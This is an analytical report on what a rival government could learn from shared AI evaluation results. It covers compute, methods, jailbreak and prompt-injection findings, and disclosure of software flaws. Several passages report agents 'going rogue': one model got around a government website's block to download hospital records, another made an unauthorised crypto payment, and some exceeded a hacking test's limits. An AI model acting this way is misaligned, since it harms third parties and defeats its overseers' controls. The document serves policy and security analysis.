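A government may want its rival to feel behind. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models competitors who choose whether to reveal their progress. It lists several reasons for revealing it, including showing strength and commitment to the race and persuading cautious competitors to drop out. One test score is unlikely to make China drop out of AI development, so a display of strength might make it spend more instead.

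Better information about timing could be most useful if both sides wanted to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that would each prefer to stop when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, but only if their rivals stop too. When the firms can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to stop first. Regular, dated test results could help show whether a promised pause was real, although a developer could still hide a model by never submitting it for testing.

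## What a rival could infer about computing power and research methods

A rival that knows how far ahead an American developer is will also want to know why, because the reason affects how long the lead will last. A lead that comes from having more chips lasts as long as the rival is short of chips, while one that comes from a better training method can vanish once the method gets out. Test results offer some evidence about both, but much less about chips than a reader might assume from the precise figures.

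### From a test bill to computing power

A detailed test record lists how many attempts were made, how long each took, how many tokens the model read and wrote, and what the run cost. For example, Constantin gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the British Zero Energy test as $168 a run.

To turn that bill into an amount of computing, a rival needs a price per token and the number of active parameters, the parts of the model that take part in producing each token. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of active parameters, so suppose it is 200 billion, and suppose that tokens cost $10 per million on average. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so

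tokens = $168 ÷ $10 per million = 16.8 million

operations = 2 × 200 billion × 16.8 million ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁸

An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick, could do that much arithmetic in just under two hours at its full rated speed, which chips rarely reach in practice.

The price is the least certain assumption. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists prices per million tokens of $40 for output, $8 for input and $0.40 for cached input. Cached input is text that the model has already processed and for which the intermediate results are stored. Agents use a lot of it because they reread the history of their work at every step.

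| Assumed average price per million tokens | Tokens for $168 | Operations by the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| $40 (output only) | 4.2 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| $10 | 16.8 million | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| $0.85 | 198 million | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| $0.40 (cached input only) | 420 million | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |

The figure of $0.85 per million tokens comes from an earlier British test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An average of $10 per million may therefore be more than ten times too high for this kind of work.

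However, the lower rows of the table overstate the computing, because cached tokens need little new arithmetic. Suppose the bill covered 200 million cached tokens ($80), 6 million tokens of new input ($48) and 1 million of output ($40). The model would have handled 207 million tokens, but only 7 million would have needed the full calculation, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than half the original estimate, even though the model handled twelve times as many tokens.

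A rival could narrow the range by also using the run time, which is another small case of the mosaic effect. If it measures the public model's writing speed at no more than 50 tokens a second, and only one copy of the model was writing at a time, then a 15.4-hour run could produce at most 2.8 million tokens of output, worth $111. At least a third of the bill must then have been for input.

This work gives the rival a rough estimate of what it costs OpenAI to run the model. The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, since OpenAI presumably charges more than its costs. The rival can't infer the model's size from it, because a small model with a large profit margin can have the same price as a large model with a small margin.

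The other entries in the record mostly describe the tester, UK AISI. It spent about $2,000 on twelve runs at $168 each. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and twelve runs of 15.4 hours wouldn't fit into four days back to back, so it must have done some of them at the same time.

Token counts are more useful when a government also reports how far the model had got at each point. The AI Security Institute published such a curve for The Last Ones, its easier network, showing how much each model gains from a bigger budget, up to 100 million tokens. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra used "far fewer output tokens" than its predecessor on one hacking test. A rival can measure the curve itself once a model is on sale, so it would learn most from a government's curve before release.

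### Why running costs say little about training

Analysts usually estimate the first stage of training at six operations per active parameter per token of training text. The imagined model with 200 billion active parameters would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ to train on 100 trillion. Both versions would cost the same to run, so a rival could not distinguish them by the cost of testing.

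The two scales are also very far apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. At the $10 price, 10²⁶ operations is as much arithmetic as about 15 million of the $168 runs. Nobody needs a test record to estimate the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, because the figures in DeepSeek's technical report give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

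A rival might instead try to estimate a model's training compute from its ability, assuming that better models need more training. That assumption would have misled it in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, a pattern that would have required about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5. OpenAI broke that pattern with GPT-5. Its earlier, very large model, GPT-4.5, had been a disappointment, and Epoch AI's Josh You believes that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

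Falling prices also make comparisons between bills unreliable. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, so GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job for 61% less. But OpenAI had cut its prices in the meantime, by 20% for new input and output and apparently by 60% for cached input. If UK AISI used list prices, the cuts alone would have brought $429 down to $343 for a run with no cached tokens, and to $172 for a run with almost all cached tokens. The model itself could therefore account for a further reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The shorter run time suggests that the model needed less work, but faster servers would also have shortened it.

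Prices are falling quickly but unevenly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of tokens at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Another study it cites found that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 on another. Even if costs fall only tenfold a year, a six-month-old bill is about three times what the same work would cost now.

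Hardware changes also make it harder to infer computing power from dollar figures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A dollar figure from last year therefore corresponds to a different amount of computing today, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Better public evidence about chips

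A rival can find estimates of an American developer's computing power in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI combined developers' disclosures of their electrical power with financial filings, outside analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. It converted everything into the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
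|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI supplied much of the evidence about its own computing power. It reported using about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

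Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Outsiders can study China's computing capacity in much the same way. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

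An official chip count accurate to within about 5% would still give a rival some new information. By the formula for lead times, the gain would be about 1.8 bits about OpenAI's chips and 2.5 bits about Google DeepMind's. A current count would add more, because developers' fleets have grown so much since December 2025. But a chip count isn't a test result, and the public descriptions of CAISI's agreements don't mention chip counts. The decision value is also doubtful, because Chinese developers know that they are short of advanced chips and would hardly change their plans on learning that OpenAI had 1.6 million rather than 1.8 million.

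A rival would learn much more from how a developer divides its computing power than from the total. Anyone who saw the breakdown by subject area that Anthropic gave METR would learn about the company's research methods, because they would know which kinds of training Anthropic thought worth the computing power.

### Existence proofs, pointers and recipes

A rival can learn about a method at three levels of detail. An existence proof shows only that something works, a pointer shows which approach worked, and a recipe gives the details needed to repeat it. In testing, those details are the exact elicitation methods.

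Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model on a network that no model has broken into before. Telling Beijing that the model succeeded would provide an existence proof. Adding that the model did so by running twenty copies of itself that shared notes would provide a pointer. Sharing the software that coordinates the copies and the instructions each one receives would provide the recipe.

Proof that an ability exists is valuable to a rival that would otherwise not have tried to reproduce it. Suppose that trying takes resources worth 10 points and brings in 40 points if the ability is possible. A rival that puts the chance at 20% expects to get back only 8 points, so it doesn't try. Once it knows that the ability exists, it expects a net gain of 30 points from trying. A rival that already put the chance at 50% expects to get back 20 points and would have tried anyway, so the same news doesn't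 change its decision.

A pointer shortens the search for the right approach. If ten approaches look equally promising, only one works and each takes a month to test, a rival that knows only that the goal is reachable will need 5.5 months on average to find the right one, compared with one month if it has a pointer. A recipe also spares the rival the trial and error within that approach, which can be most of the work.

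AI may be narrowing the difference between being told which approach to use and being told how to carry it out, because agents can do much of the trial and error. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. The better agents become at this, the more a government reveals by naming an approach.

### What DeepSeek learned from o1

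The best-known test of these ideas came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The announcement included charts showing that the model's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Rivals could learn from this that the approach worked and which direction to pursue. But OpenAI published no training details, and it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

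DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after o1's debut. The finished version, R1, followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the debut, and DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

DeepSeek appears to have learned what to do from OpenAI's o1. The R1 paper credits the o1 models with being the first to improve results through longer reasoning. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also released reasoning models within about four months of o1's debut, as one would expect if all three had learned from the same announcement.

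But DeepSeek had already done much of the groundwork. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper about mathematics that included the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. The general idea wasn't secret either. News reports had been describing a reasoning project at OpenAI since late 2023. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

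OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. Such distillation could have helped with R1, but it doesn't explain the central result well. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following the required format, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

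Sixty-nine days is very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing. DeepSeek most likely already had the tools and perhaps an early project, and put more people and chips on the work because of o1. In terms of the example above, it was probably closer to the rival at 50% than to the one at 20%. This one case isn't conclusive, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done if OpenAI had said nothing about o1.

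OpenAI gave the American and British safety institutes early access to a research version of o1 before the September release. If either institute had shared a score with Beijing, DeepSeek might have learned some weeks sooner that such a model was possible, but it would not have had the charts that showed where the improvement came from. The institutes published their joint report on o1 four weeks after DeepSeek's preview, when such models were already widely known to exist.

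### Tests as training targets

R1 also makes the tests themselves riskier to share. DeepSeek's method needs problems with answers that a computer can check, and a good dangerous-capability evaluation consists of such problems. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of a model's ability to help with offensive hacking could also help train that ability into a model.

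In the hidden-flag exercise, for example, a developer can let its model attempt the break-in many times, have a program check each attempt for the right string, and adjust the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. The model practices on the tester's isolated computer, and the scoring program supplies the reward. The developer can do this without knowing how to carry out the attack.

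This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. With a 10% chance on each try, a batch of 64 tries will almost certainly include a success. With a 0.1% chance, 94% of batches contain none, and the model learns nothing from them. A rival that is well behind would therefore gain little from training on Zero Energy if the only reward came at the end. A test that gives partial credit is more useful for training. On The Last Ones, for example, a developer could give a model that finishes 16 of the 32 steps a bigger reward than one that finishes 10.

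A developer also wants hundreds or thousands of exercises, because a model that trains on only twenty may memorise them. One official test set is too small to train on by itself, but a developer could use it as a pattern for making more exercises.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a less direct use. A developer trying to build a dangerous ability needs a way to tell whether it is making progress, and a good quantitative test provides one. Bucknall and colleagues think joint work on tests is unlikely to directly advance the world's best models, because testing measures a model without improving it. A hard test can still become a target that developers everywhere compete to beat, although Bucknall and colleagues note that this is welcome when the test measures safety.

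Bucknall and colleagues consider elicitation methods particularly sensitive because a rival can immediately apply them to its own models. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks without any training. Some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions.

A bigger computing budget is another simple way to raise a score. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual compute limits changes how capable agents appear. According to The Decoder, success rates rose by up to 25%, with the clearest gains in hacking and software, and newer models benefited most. A rival that learned this from a shared test could act on it the same day, but UK AISI has already published it.

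Transcripts can also be used to train models. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's models, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. Government testers produce more material than that. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in a single case study, and many of its transcripts run to dozens of pages. If an official tester's transcripts include the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers, a rival couldn't get the same material by paying for access.

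### How much of this is already public

A rival can learn how to run a competent test from public material, without an exchange. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, its testing software, in April 2024 and dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. It has since published a protocol for elicitation experiments, tools for analysing transcripts and, in June 2026, more of its research software.

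Some published tests cover abilities that worry governments. RepliBench measures whether a model could copy itself without human help, and SandboxEscapeBench measures whether it can break out of the kind of software container testers use to confine it. These tests have been public for months or years, so a developer in Beijing could already have used them as training targets for either ability.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish testing infrastructure, such as Inspect, from the tests themselves. Infrastructure runs whatever tests are loaded into it, so sharing it doesn't give a rival a measure of progress or a way to raise scores. Governments have also worked together without sharing their private tests. In a joint exercise on agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. The participants took their tasks from public benchmarks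 and concentrated on problems of method. Earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly alter the results.

The public collection does not include Zero Energy itself, classified questions about weapons, or the prompts and tools that work best on the newest models. Zero Energy took five months of specialist work to build, so a copy could save a rival up to that much work, or none if the rival already has a similar network. The prompts and tools probably lose their value faster, because developers build the best elicitation methods into their next models, as they did with step-by-step reasoning.

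RAND raises the objection that China's researchers are skilled enough to find most of these secrets anyway, so withholding them only causes a delay. It accepts that this is partly true, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading developers becomes much faster. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes that reply stronger than it was in January 2025. The reply applies to recipes and private test tasks, which could save a rival months, but hardly to a method that anyone can download, because an official copy saves no time.

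## What a rival could learn about exploitable weaknesses

A test can also reveal a flaw that someone could exploit the same day. A government that examines a model may find a gap in its safeguards or a fault in the product built around it. The model may also find holes in other companies' software. If the test copies a real network, a successful run shows where that network is weak. Developers usually disclose that such weaknesses exist, or how many there are, but withhold the details an attacker would need.

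### Gaps in a model's safeguards

Developers publish many figures on how often their safeguards hold. Two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan used 1,810 examples of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read. An attacker given 15 attempts had, on average, an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27% against its predecessor.

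A rival can't use a percentage score to get past a safeguard, and it would gain little from learning that a gap exists, because it should already assume so. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the effort its experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The existence of a particular gap is sometimes public too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a "universal" jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew out forbidden content on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

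The valuable part of a vulnerability finding is the attack method, and government testers are unusually well placed to discover one. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), when the British team attacked the company's biological safeguards that year, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the software that monitors users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The team produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some on failures that would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

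By the end of that work, anyone trying to develop a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned them. A rival that received a finished method would skip the development stage, when it would most likely be caught. It could then use abilities that the public version of the model normally refuses to provide, at least until OpenAI fixed the weakness.

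### Flaws in products built on a model

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, lets a model browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites.

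CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, it combined them with another technique, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. An official who had reviewed each flaw separately, with CAISI's first opinion attached, might have cleared both as harmless.

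OpenAI made the case public in a blog post that September, after the flaws were fixed. It reported the number of flaws, what an attacker could have done with them, the success rate and how quickly they were fixed. System cards give similar overall rates for attacks on agents, but a card describes a product at one moment, and testers may find a flaw like this only after launch.

### Flaws that models find in other software

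Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview created the same problem on a much larger scale. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic described only a handful in detail.

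The company follows coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to repair it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual timetable as 90 days from discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix so that users can install it.

In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a "hash" of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work backward from the code to the description, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can check that it produces the same code and so confirm that the company was telling the truth about what it had found. Anthropic's public ledger gives only the hash and a date until the company has reported the flaw. The company then adds the severity, and it names the software and the type of flaw once the disclosure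 period ends.

The totals are public. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains covers findings by all Claude models in open-source software, which is free for anyone to inspect and reuse. On 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
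| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Anthropic reported 3,225 of the 5,087 findings without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. The firms' confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't bother to fix. But Anthropic says that many real flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Its private records therefore describe thousands of weaknesses that it can't yet discuss, in software that governments and companies use worldwide.

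OpenAI was similarly discreet about Astra. It disclosed that the model had broken through the defences of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system, but it named neither product.

### Gaps in a country's defences

A developer usually has little to publish about weaknesses in national infrastructure because governments have the plans and it doesn't. The public British tests use invented targets, such as the company in Zero Energy. Another British range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, the equipment that runs a factory or power plant. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 failed to complete it. Anthropic said that by late May, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both ranges the institute had at the time.

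A rival learns from such a result that a model can attack industrial systems of that general type, but not whether a particular power station is vulnerable. If a government built a faithful copy of a real utility's network, the transcript of a successful run would be close to a plan for attacking the original. Even the score would be sensitive if the rival knew which utility the test had copied. NIST announced that CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but there is no public evidence that CAISI has run such an exercise.

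Agents have also exposed weaknesses in real systems by accident. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a framework for publishing such cases, after journalists and safety researchers had reported some of them first. The framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold a case (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October OpenAI's incident page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

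One of the two most serious cases added that month involved a government website. When the site blocked an internal OpenAI model's request for hospital data, the model got around the block and downloaded 24 years of records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not name the website and did not immediately respond when asked which one it was. The company published what the model had done and parts of its written reasoning, which included several questions about whether its actions were ethical. The site's name would be the most useful detail to an intelligence service, because it would identify a government site whose access controls had failed at least once.

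The published reports also show that OpenAI took until September to discover that a model had made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June. A rival can infer that the company's monitoring had a large gap last summer. OpenAI says it has since extended the monitoring to all its reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, and has cut models off from the live internet during training and tests.

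System cards can also describe incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collected 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. It found that the published accounts often gave so little information that it was hard to judge how serious an incident was.

### Why a flaw can be worth more than a score

A yes-or-no finding about a model removes at most one bit of uncertainty. If a rival knows that one of 1,000 equally likely programs has a serious flaw, learning which one would remove about ten bits. The rival could also act on that immediately, whereas learning that an American model is slightly better than expected may not change any of the rival's plans.

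Trust also matters less for software flaws. A rival largely has to trust a reported score for an unreleased model, but it can check a flaw in its own laboratory. Details of a flaw could therefore be very valuable to Beijing even if it thoroughly distrusts the government that shared them.

Carlini and colleagues give a rough idea of how much searching a pointer can save. They ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, a bug 27 years old, cost less than $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so someone who had known where to look might have saved more than 99% of the bill. (The saving is smaller for a searcher who wants every flaw, since the other runs produced several dozen more findings.)

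A state can easily afford $20,000, but it may not have a model good enough to do the search. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A rival whose best model matched Opus 4.6 would gain far more from a list of flaws, especially one that included working attacks, than a rival that could run a Mythos-class model.

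That advantage is temporary. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Once Chinese developers have such models, they can find many of the same flaws in the same public code, and an American list will mainly save them time.

### How quickly repairs end the value

If Beijing had learned of the ChatGPT Agent flaws on the day CAISI reported them, it would have had about one business day to use them before OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI runs the product on its own computers, so one repair protected every customer, and Beijing could not have used the flaws by the time OpenAI published the case in September.

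Developers can also repair the safeguards on a hosted model fairly quickly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and the British institute met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round of attacks. The company also checks new models against old jailbreaks, so a method it knows about is unlikely to keep working. A rival might still adapt the method to another company's model, whose developer doesn't know about it.

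Flaws in open-source software last much longer, because the maintainers, often volunteers, must write a fix, which every user must then install. In May Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them, so the average presumably leaves out most of the slow cases. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

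At the time, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most of the 90-day periods had barely begun. In November, the share of flaws known to be patched was still only 12%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one covers flaws of every severity and the company kept adding new reports. The later figure also leaves out some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. Still, patching had clearly not caught up with discovery.

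Under the policy that Carlini and colleagues describe, the details of a flaw become public no later than 135 days after Anthropic reports it. A rival that received them on the first day could have a head start of more than four months over the public. If it received them on day 120, the head start would be 15 days at most. After publication, the flaw may still be useful against anyone who hasn't installed the fix, but the rival can learn about it from the public details.

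Weaknesses in a country's infrastructure probably last the longest. An operator may have to replace equipment or shut down a plant to fix one, and what a rival learns about the layout of a utility's network can remain true for years. The age of a test result is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to share, since a rival may still be able to exploit a year-old weakness in a water system but not a week-old flaw in a hosted chatbot.

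### When both countries have the same weakness

Much of the software on Anthropic's dashboard is as common in China as in the United States. It includes the Linux operating system and OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic. A warning about a flaw in such software would help Chinese defenders protect their networks and Chinese hackers attack American ones.

AI models from different countries can share weaknesses. British testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, so Chinese models probably have them too, and agents from any country can encounter malicious instructions in the material they read. Americans have a reason to want Chinese developers to fix these problems, because a criminal who takes over a Chinese company's agent, or gets past a Chinese model's safeguards, may use it against an American bank.

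Suppose a warning would lead Chinese developers to repair their models, sparing the United States 20 points of harm from such criminals. Suppose also that American models still have the same flaw, and that a Chinese attack exploiting it would do the United States 50 points of harm. The warning then does the United States more harm than good if it raises the chance of that attack by more than 40 percentage points (0.4 × 50 = 20). Once American companies have fixed their own models, the warning no longer carries this risk and is worth the full 20 points, however hostile China is.

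The same holds if Beijing already knew about the flaw, since a warning then doesn't help its hackers, but Washington can rarely be sure of this. The argument is even harder to apply to open-source software, because American users install fixes at different speeds and some never do. With a flaw in a hosted model, the government sharing it can at least confirm that its own side is safe.

### Where a rival fits into coordinated disclosure

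Under the existing rules of coordinated disclosure, the person who can repair a flaw hears about it first and everyone else hears later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies these rules to flaws in other organisations' software, including those its AI agents find.

A rival government seldom has a claim to early notice under these rules. If CAISI finds a flaw in an American product, Beijing can't fix it. If the flaw is in open-source software, Chinese users can wait for the maintainers' fix like everyone else. If it is in a Chinese model or product, CAISI should tell the Chinese developer first, which it could do without a diplomatic agreement. An American official who wanted to tell Beijing about unpatched flaws in American products would need a good reason to depart from normal practice.

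The rules fit less well when the danger is an ability rather than a fault. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for this case, in which anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare for the danger, to give them as much time as possible before the public hears. In one of the paper's examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure first.

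O'Brien and colleagues designed the scheme for one country. In their other example, an improved open-source tool makes it easier to design pathogens, and governments gradually develop countermeasures. Here a rival government is arguably a defender too, since an epidemic wouldn't stop at its border. It would need to know what kind of danger to prepare for, but might not need details of how the tool produced it. The two governments could send such a warning through the channel for AI incidents they agreed on in September.

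Deciding what to report would be difficult, since many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought current definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. If the duty to report is unclear, companies may send the coordinator many trivial cases to avoid liability, or withhold serious ones because they doubt the law will protect them. Even partners' procedures for notifying each other are still immature. According to OpenAI, the British institute told it on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test that began on 25 July. OpenAI afterwards called for clearer procedures for reporting such incidents.

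### When the test itself is secret

The questions and answers in tests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons may be more dangerous than anything they reveal about the model. Developers avoid this problem in public by testing related but safer abilities, as in Astra's tests on bat coronaviruses and viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges that such tasks are less directly relevant to a threat than the abilities it wants to measure.

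OpenAI also publishes some scores without the answers that earned them. For example, it reports in the card that Astra gave the first answer to receive full credit in one of SecureBio's tests of evading checks on DNA orders, and that SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the approach would be practical.

A government with access to secret weapons research can test a model's dangerous ability directly, but its questions may then reveal as much to a rival as its marking. A question shows which step the examiners consider difficult or important. If the model gives ten different answers that seem equally plausible to a rival, and an examiner marks one of them correct, the mark removes 3.3 bits of the rival's uncertainty about the weapon.

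A software update can't undo the disclosure of how a weapon works, because the information remains true, and a defence such as a vaccine can take years to develop. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so it may learn less from test results about nuclear weapons than a country without them would. But it could still infer from the choice of questions what American specialists know, and sharing the material with a second government adds another place from which a terrorist group might steal it.

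Sharing only the score from a secret test avoids most of this danger, but a score alone is hard to use. If Washington reported that a model had scored 40% on a classified weapons test, Beijing wouldn't know whether the questions were harder than those in a textbook, or what an expert would have scored. The more Washington explained the score, the more of the test it would reveal.

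## Choosing what to share, in what form and when

Washington could give Beijing the same test result in several forms, and Beijing would learn very different things from each. The following example, whose details and numbers are all invented, shows the differences.

### One result, offered five ways

In March 2027 an American developer lets CAISI test a model it plans to release in June. CAISI has built a network like the British Zero Energy, but harder to break into because security staff watch for intruders and respond. With its safeguards off, the model breaks in on 14 of 20 attempts. The best model on sale succeeds on two of 20.

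The 14 successes came when several copies of the model worked as a team, using software that CAISI's testers wrote. One copy alone succeeded in only eight of 20 attempts. In one of the team's successful runs, the model got in through a previously unknown flaw in a real brand of firewall, and the manufacturer has not yet fixed the flaw. Beijing reads system cards and uses released models, and it assumes that American developers have a model for about three months before they release it.

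Washington is considering five offers:

- The test method. In March it describes the network, the rules and the way of counting successes, but keeps the team software and the network itself.
- A threshold statement. In March it tells Beijing that the developer has a model that can break into a defended company network more often than not.
- A score band. In July, after the developer has published a system card, it reports that the model succeeded between 50% and 75% of the time.
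- An exact, dated score. In March it reports 14 successes out of 20 on 10 March, and two out of 20 for the best model on sale.
- Transcripts and settings. In March it hands over the dated record of all 20 team runs, including the model's written reasoning, along with the team software.

In the ratings below, "low" means the offer adds some detail but would probably change none of Beijing's plans. "Medium" means it could change one plan, and "high" means it could change several or give Beijing an ability it lacks.

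| Offer | Timelines | Computing power | Research methods | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | None | None | Low | Low |
| Threshold statement, March | Medium | None | Low | Low |
| Score band, July | Low | None | None | None |
| Exact, dated score, March | High | None | Low | Low |
| Transcripts and settings, March | High | Low | High | High |

On timelines, the threshold statement gives Beijing three months' warning. Suppose its networks need new defences that take four months to build, and it would otherwise wait for the system card before starting. With the warning it finishes in July rather than October, so its networks are exposed for one month after the release rather than four. The exact score gives the same warning but rates higher because Beijing can also estimate the developer's lead by comparing the score with that of a model it can buy. Once it has a later score,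 it can work out the developer's pace too.

Both ratings depend on what Beijing already expects. If it thinks the model has an even chance of crossing the threshold, a statement it fully believes removes one bit of uncertainty. If Washington instead used OpenAI's published Critical level, which both Astra models reached in 2026, Beijing might already be 95% sure that a newer model would reach it. The statement would then remove 0.29 bits on average and probably change nothing. The exact score would lose most of its value if Washington left out the comparison, because 70% on a network Beijing has never seen could be a strong result or a weak one.

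Only the transcripts and settings reveal anything about computing power, and they mostly show how much a test run uses. This information would matter more if the model had succeeded only with thousands of copies working at once. Beijing would then learn that an attacker short of chips couldn't use the ability, and might decide to delay its defences.

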